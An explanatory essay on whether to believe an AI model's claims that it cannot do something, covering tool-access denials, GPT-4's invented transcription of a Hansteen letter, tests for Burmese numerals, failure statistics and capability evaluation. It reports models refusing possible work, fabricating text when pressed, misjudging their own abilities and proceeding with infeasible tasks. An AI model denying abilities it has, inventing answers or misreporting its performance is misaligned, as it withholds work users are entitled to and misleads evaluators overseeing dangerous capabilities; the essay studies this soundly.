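An older report, *Claude 4 sonnet sometimes says it can't use MCP's*, raises the same difficulty. (MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) A Cursor user describes a model that worked well on one computer but denied having "any tools at all" on another. The model quoted an instruction saying it had none. If that instruction really was in its prompt, the model was repeating what Cursor had put there, and the fault was in the software.

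In December 2025 a customer selected Gemini's image mode, but Gemini replied that it was "an AI text model" and could not output an image file. BearBaby (2025) reported this in *Using Gemini Nano Banana AI to generate an image* on Google's developer forum, where nobody from Google explained it. The request may have gone to a text model without the image generator attached, in which case the reply was accurate about that model but wrong about the product the customer had paid for. BearBaby asked Gemini about the problem and took its agreement as confirmation of a serious fault, but a chatbot's agreement with an angry customer is very weak evidence.

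Anthropic now tells Claude to check before it denies having a tool. Its chat product keeps some tools out of the prompt until the model searches for them, so Claude could accurately describe the tools in its prompt and still be wrong about which are available. Under the Claude Opus 4.7 system prompt, quoted in Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), a claim to lack access "is only correct after tool_search confirms no matching tool exists". This check works only for access, because a model has no list of its skills to search.

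### A change of mind proves nothing by itself

When a model says it cannot do a task, asking again often produces an answer. Users need to check that answer before concluding that the model was wrong about its ability, but many skip this step.

Rockenberger (2023), a researcher at the University of Oslo, gave GPT-4 an image of a handwritten letter by the Norwegian astronomer Christopher Hansteen. GPT-4 dated the letter "Tübingen 15 October 1818", suggested the language might be German, and said it could not provide a full and accurate transcription. Rockenberger then told it that Hansteen had written the letter to his wife, and asked for the first two lines below the date. GPT-4 apologised for its "oversight" and produced an affectionate German opening that addressed "Christe" and said the letter was written in great haste.

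None of it was right. Hansteen wrote the letter in Dano-Norwegian from Tobolsk, Siberia, on 18 October 1828, and it opens by thanking his wife, Johanne, for two comforting letters. Rockenberger suspects that GPT-4 wrote what a husband of the period would typically have written. GPT-4's first reply, that it could not transcribe the letter, was accurate and therefore better, but a user without the published transcription might have preferred the second.

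The hint in the second prompt probably made matters worse. It didn't describe the shapes on the page, but it gave GPT-4 enough information to invent a plausible letter. Anyone who rewords a request to get past a refusal should leave out details the model could use to guess the answer.

GPT-4 did much better with a German book printed in 1674, whose text Rockenberger had already transcribed. It got most of the first ten lines right, though it modernised spellings and replaced "hocherleuchten" (most enlightened) with "hochgelahrten" (most learned). It added a warning that the old typeface might have caused mistakes, similar to its warning about the letter. Since the usable transcription and the invented one came with similar warnings, a reader could tell them apart only by checking them against a correct text.

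### Testing a claim about skill

A test of whether a model can read Burmese numerals might go as follows.

1. Choose 30 different three-digit numbers in which every digit appears several times, and write them in Burmese digits. Keep the answers out of the prompt.
2. Give the model each number in a new conversation and ask for it in Hindu-Arabic digits.
3. Repeat the test with another wording, including one that fixes the form of the reply, such as "Write only the number".
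4. Repeat it again with a table of the ten digits in the prompt.
5. Mark every reply as right, wrong or no answer, whatever the model says about its ability. Count apologies separately.

Using a new conversation for each number keeps the model's apology for one number out of the prompt for the next. Paturi and colleagues found that earlier messages can make models recover answers or lose them. The models lost 1,056 answers when the unneeded tool appeared, and 410 of these came back after the model had used the tool for another question. But the same history made the models lose 232 answers that they had previously kept.

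A tester can reword the request to find out whether the model has a fixed inability or refuses only under certain prompts. Supplying the digit table, which modestly improved arithmetic in tests by Reddy and colleagues, shows whether the model can apply a chart. A model that succeeds only with the table may not know the digits, so a tester should report results with and without it separately.

Scoring the model's output catches both false claims of inability and false claims of ability. If the model writes "I'm sorry, I can't read this script reliably, but it may be 373" and the number is 373, it has read the number, whereas a model that claims to read Burmese well but answers 378 has misread it. Without a separate category for "no answer", a tester can't tell refusals from wrong answers, and the published scores for digit scripts have this problem.

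To find out how often the model is wrong when it says it can't read a number, the tester can give it the declined numbers again in the fixed format and count how many it reads correctly. If it declined 12 and then read 9 of them correctly, it could read at least three quarters of the numbers it declined.

The tester should test multiplication separately, using the same problems in familiar digits for comparison. If the model multiplies badly in both scripts, the script is not the main obstacle. The tester should also let the model write out its working, unless the aim is to find out what it can do without writing it out.

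To test a claim about access, the tester uses a tool the questions don't require instead of an unfamiliar script. Asking the same questions with and without the tool shows whether it stopped the model from answering or the model couldn't answer anyway.

### How many tries are enough?

A single correct reading is strong evidence of ability, because a model guessing a three-digit number (100 to 999) at random would be right once in 900 tries on average.

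Suppose a model that can read the digits converts 90% of numbers correctly. A correct answer is then 0.9 ÷ (1/900) = 810 times as likely from a model that can read them as from one that is guessing. If a tester starts out 99% sure that the model is guessing, the odds that it can read the digits are 1 to 99. One correct answer raises those odds to 810 to 99, a probability of about 89%.

This works only if the question is hard to guess. A guesser is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the model would need ten correct answers in a row to give comparable evidence, since the chance of guessing all ten is 1 in 1,024.

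One correct answer in 30 tries is much weaker evidence of ability than one correct answer in a single try, because a model that is only guessing has about a 3.3% chance of getting at least one of 30 numbers right. Its chance of getting two or more right is about 1 in 1,900.

A correct reading shows only that the model can read the digits in that number. A model that always misreads the digit 7 would still convert 648 of the 900 three-digit numbers correctly, or 72%, so the list should use every digit several times.

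Failures are much less informative than successes. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* separate tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave reasonably possible.

| Failures in a row | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 tries, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same limit, so after 30 failures in 30 tries the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. Reddy and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 on 30 Burmese numbers and reported a score of zero. Even if that score is genuine, the model might still be able to read one Burmese number in ten or twenty.

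A user who wants to know whether to believe a model that says it cannot read something can therefore stop testing if the first three readings are correct, because lucky guessing would produce that result only about once in 729 million tests. But a model that usually succeeds could still get all three wrong.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Thirty repetitions of the same number at temperature 0 are closer to a single try. It also assumes that the tester uses only one kind of prompt, so the limit holds only for that kind.

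### When a stated limit deserves weight

The best reason to believe a model that says it lacks access to something is documentation that confirms it. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don’t work* says that Claude can "hallucinate its capabilities", and that it has no access to email, word processors or file transfers unless someone has explicitly integrated them. The page addresses overclaims, such as a false report that Claude has sent an email, but it also supports Claude's statement that it can't send one. If the model's statement and the documentation disagree, the documentation is the better guide, provided it describes the current version.

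A model's claim that nobody could do a task can also be worth taking seriously. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist, and 91 similar requests that were possible. In total, the models refused only 31% of the impossible requests, or about 1,400 refusals, but they refused just one of the 1,547 possible ones, so their refusals were almost always right.

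Refusals are less reliable in practice, however, because real requests are seldom impossible. Suppose that 1% of requests are impossible and the models behave as they did in the benchmark. Out of 100,000 requests, they would correctly refuse about 310 of the 1,000 impossible ones and wrongly refuse about 64 of the 99,000 possible ones, so about 83% of refusals would be right. But the benchmark had only one wrong refusal, which is too few to estimate the rate of wrong refusals reliably. If the true rate were five times as high, about half of the refusals would be wrong.

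When a model says a package does not exist, the programmer should first look it up, which takes a few seconds. A model's failure to object is much weaker evidence than an objection. Dasu and colleagues found that the models they tested caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of invented names that were spelled normally.

Those refusals don't make an apology about numerals more credible. They concerned software and mathematics that don't exist, whereas GPT-4 could read the digits it apologized for being unable to read.

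When a mistake could be serious, it can be reasonable to act on a stated limit even if it is probably false. If a chatbot says that it can't reliably read the dose on a Thai medicine label, the user should ask a pharmacist. Pressing the chatbot may produce a number, but someone who can't read Thai digits can't tell whether it is right. Trying again is reasonable for a price on a menu. If the digits are already text, ordinary software can convert them exactly, so there is no need to find out whether the model can.

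### How people respond to a model's confidence

Most research on users has studied how they respond to a model's confidence in its answers, not to its claims that it cannot do something. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied on a model more or less depending on how confident it appeared. In the experiments it cites, reliable expressions of uncertainty could also improve users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

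*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) discusses the suggestion that overconfidence comes partly from post-training, because the people who rate replies prefer confident ones. But it also cites one study in which stating a medium level of uncertainty increased trust.

How an interface displays uncertainty may matter less than one would expect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with displays that marked uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations, or for the whole output. Participants' average confidence in the model's responses ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with no significant difference between the four conditions. In every condition, they were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong. The display did affect participants' confidence in their own final answers, which was higher with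 marked tokens than with marked relations.

Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University suggest asking a chatbot how confident it is when the question is important. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that they regard low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted, even though high confidence means little. This advice is sensible when the model has given an answer, but it doesn't carry over to a claim like "I can't read this". The user then has no answer to distrust, and believing the claim may stop them from getting a correct one.

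*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates and describes how students recover from bad replies by rephrasing, adding context or starting again. These are also good ways to test a model's claim that it cannot do something, though the Hansteen letter shows why the student then has to check the new reply.

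Lemkin drew a similar lesson from the deleted database. Knowing what AI tools are like, he told Fortune, "I would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong". Nobody appears to have measured how often users challenge such claims rather than give up.

### Why evaluators can't just ask the model

Models are bad at judging which abilities they have, even when they have the information they need. This limits how much work an evaluator with hundreds of abilities to assess can save by asking the model. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* tested nine models on 1,036 tasks, each with a tool removed that every successful run had used. The models could see which tools remained and had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it.

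On average across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly decided to go ahead with infeasible tasks in 23.5% of cases, the lowest rate, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. In simulated customer service for shops and airlines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead in 99.1% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of the tasks were infeasible, so a few of the decisions to continue may have been right. Splitting the work between a model that plans and one that acts cut the average error rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

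Asking a model afterwards how well it did is no substitute for checking its answers either. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. An evaluator who relied on either estimate would have greatly overstated the model's ability.

Even a proper test can miss a false claim of inability if it scores the wrong thing. Many tests of tool use give a model credit for not calling an irrelevant tool. Paturi and colleagues point out that Flash-Lite would look nearly perfect on such a test because it seldom called the tool, even though it failed to answer about three-quarters of the questions.

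For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, a false "I can't" is the more serious error, because it could lead an evaluator to clear a model that needs safeguards. The evaluator has to give the model the task, with the tools and prompts a determined attacker would use, and report how many attempts the model made. A model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in ten, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.
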